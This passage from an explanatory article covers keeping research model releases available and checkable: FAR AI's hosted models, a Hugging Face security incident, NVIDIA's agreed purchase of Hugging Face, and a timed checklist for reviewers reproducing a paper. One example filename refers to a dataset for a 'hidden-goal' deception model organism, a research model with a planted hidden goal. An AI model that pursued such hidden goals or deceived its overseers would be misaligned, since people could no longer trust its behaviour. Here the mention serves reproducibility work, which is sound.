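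By June 2026, FAR AI listed only 632 models. It is unclear whether it deleted the others, made them private or moved them. Some of its newer names are much clearer. For example, "hidden-goal-model-organism-deception-dataset-gemma3-27b-v1" identifies the planted behaviour, the type of file and the model. Authors can also group a paper's files into one collection and leave out leftover training runs.

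Someone might also alter hosted files without their owners noticing. After an intrusion in July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (apps hosted on the site). If a paper includes hashes of its released files, readers can check their copies against them instead of relying on this assurance.

The hub's ownership may also change. NVIDIA agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to keep it open to every model builder and to other companies' hardware. In a regulatory filing, it also committed to let users keep uploading and downloading the models and datasets they choose, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Confirms $13 Billion Deal To Acquire Open-Weight AI Platform Hugging Face*. NVIDIA expects the purchase to close in the first half of 2027. The US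 Department of Justice has asked whether the deal would give NVIDIA control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to unnamed sources in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*.

NVIDIA has promised openness, but it hasn't guaranteed how long any file will stay online. Hugging Face could also have changed its storage rules as an independent company. A second copy in an archive protects against losing files from the hub, whoever owns it.

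### A checklist for a reviewer with two hours

The human judges in the MechEvalAgent study spent an average of 3.35 hours on each human-written repository, so a reviewer with two hours should focus on the paper's main claim. If the model is too large to run, the reviewer can use saved activations or a remote service such as NDIF.

A sample of the test data is usually enough to check a reported accuracy. If a paper reports 93% accuracy and the reviewer reruns 100 randomly chosen test items, a result between about 88% and 98% is consistent with the claim, while a result of 75% needs an explanation.

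| Minutes | Check | What a pass establishes | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | List the main claims and open every link while logged out | The public files exist and cover the claims | Whether they work |
| 5 | Look for a base-model revision, a lock file, safetensors files and a licence | Readers can get the same versions and load the weights without running hidden code | Whether other scripts in the release are safe |
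| 10 | Compare the hashes of the files needed for the main claim with those in the paper | The files haven't changed since the authors listed them | Whether the authors listed the right files |
| 20 | Install everything on a clean machine and run the smallest example | The basic setup is complete | Whether the other experiments run |
| 15 | Recompute one main figure or table from the saved outputs | The analysis gives the published numbers | Whether the outputs came from the released model |
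| 30 | Rerun the main evaluation on a random sample | The released files give roughly the reported result | Whether the result means what the authors claim |
| 15 | Try new prompts and a control, such as the base model or a random vector | The result doesn't depend entirely on the authors' examples | Whether it holds in other models |
| 10 | Compare the central equation with the code that computes it | That part of the method matches the paper, which running the ROME code would not have shown | Whether there are errors elsewhere |
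| 10 | Record the commands, hardware, versions and unchecked claims | Others can repeat the review | Anything the reviewer didn't test |
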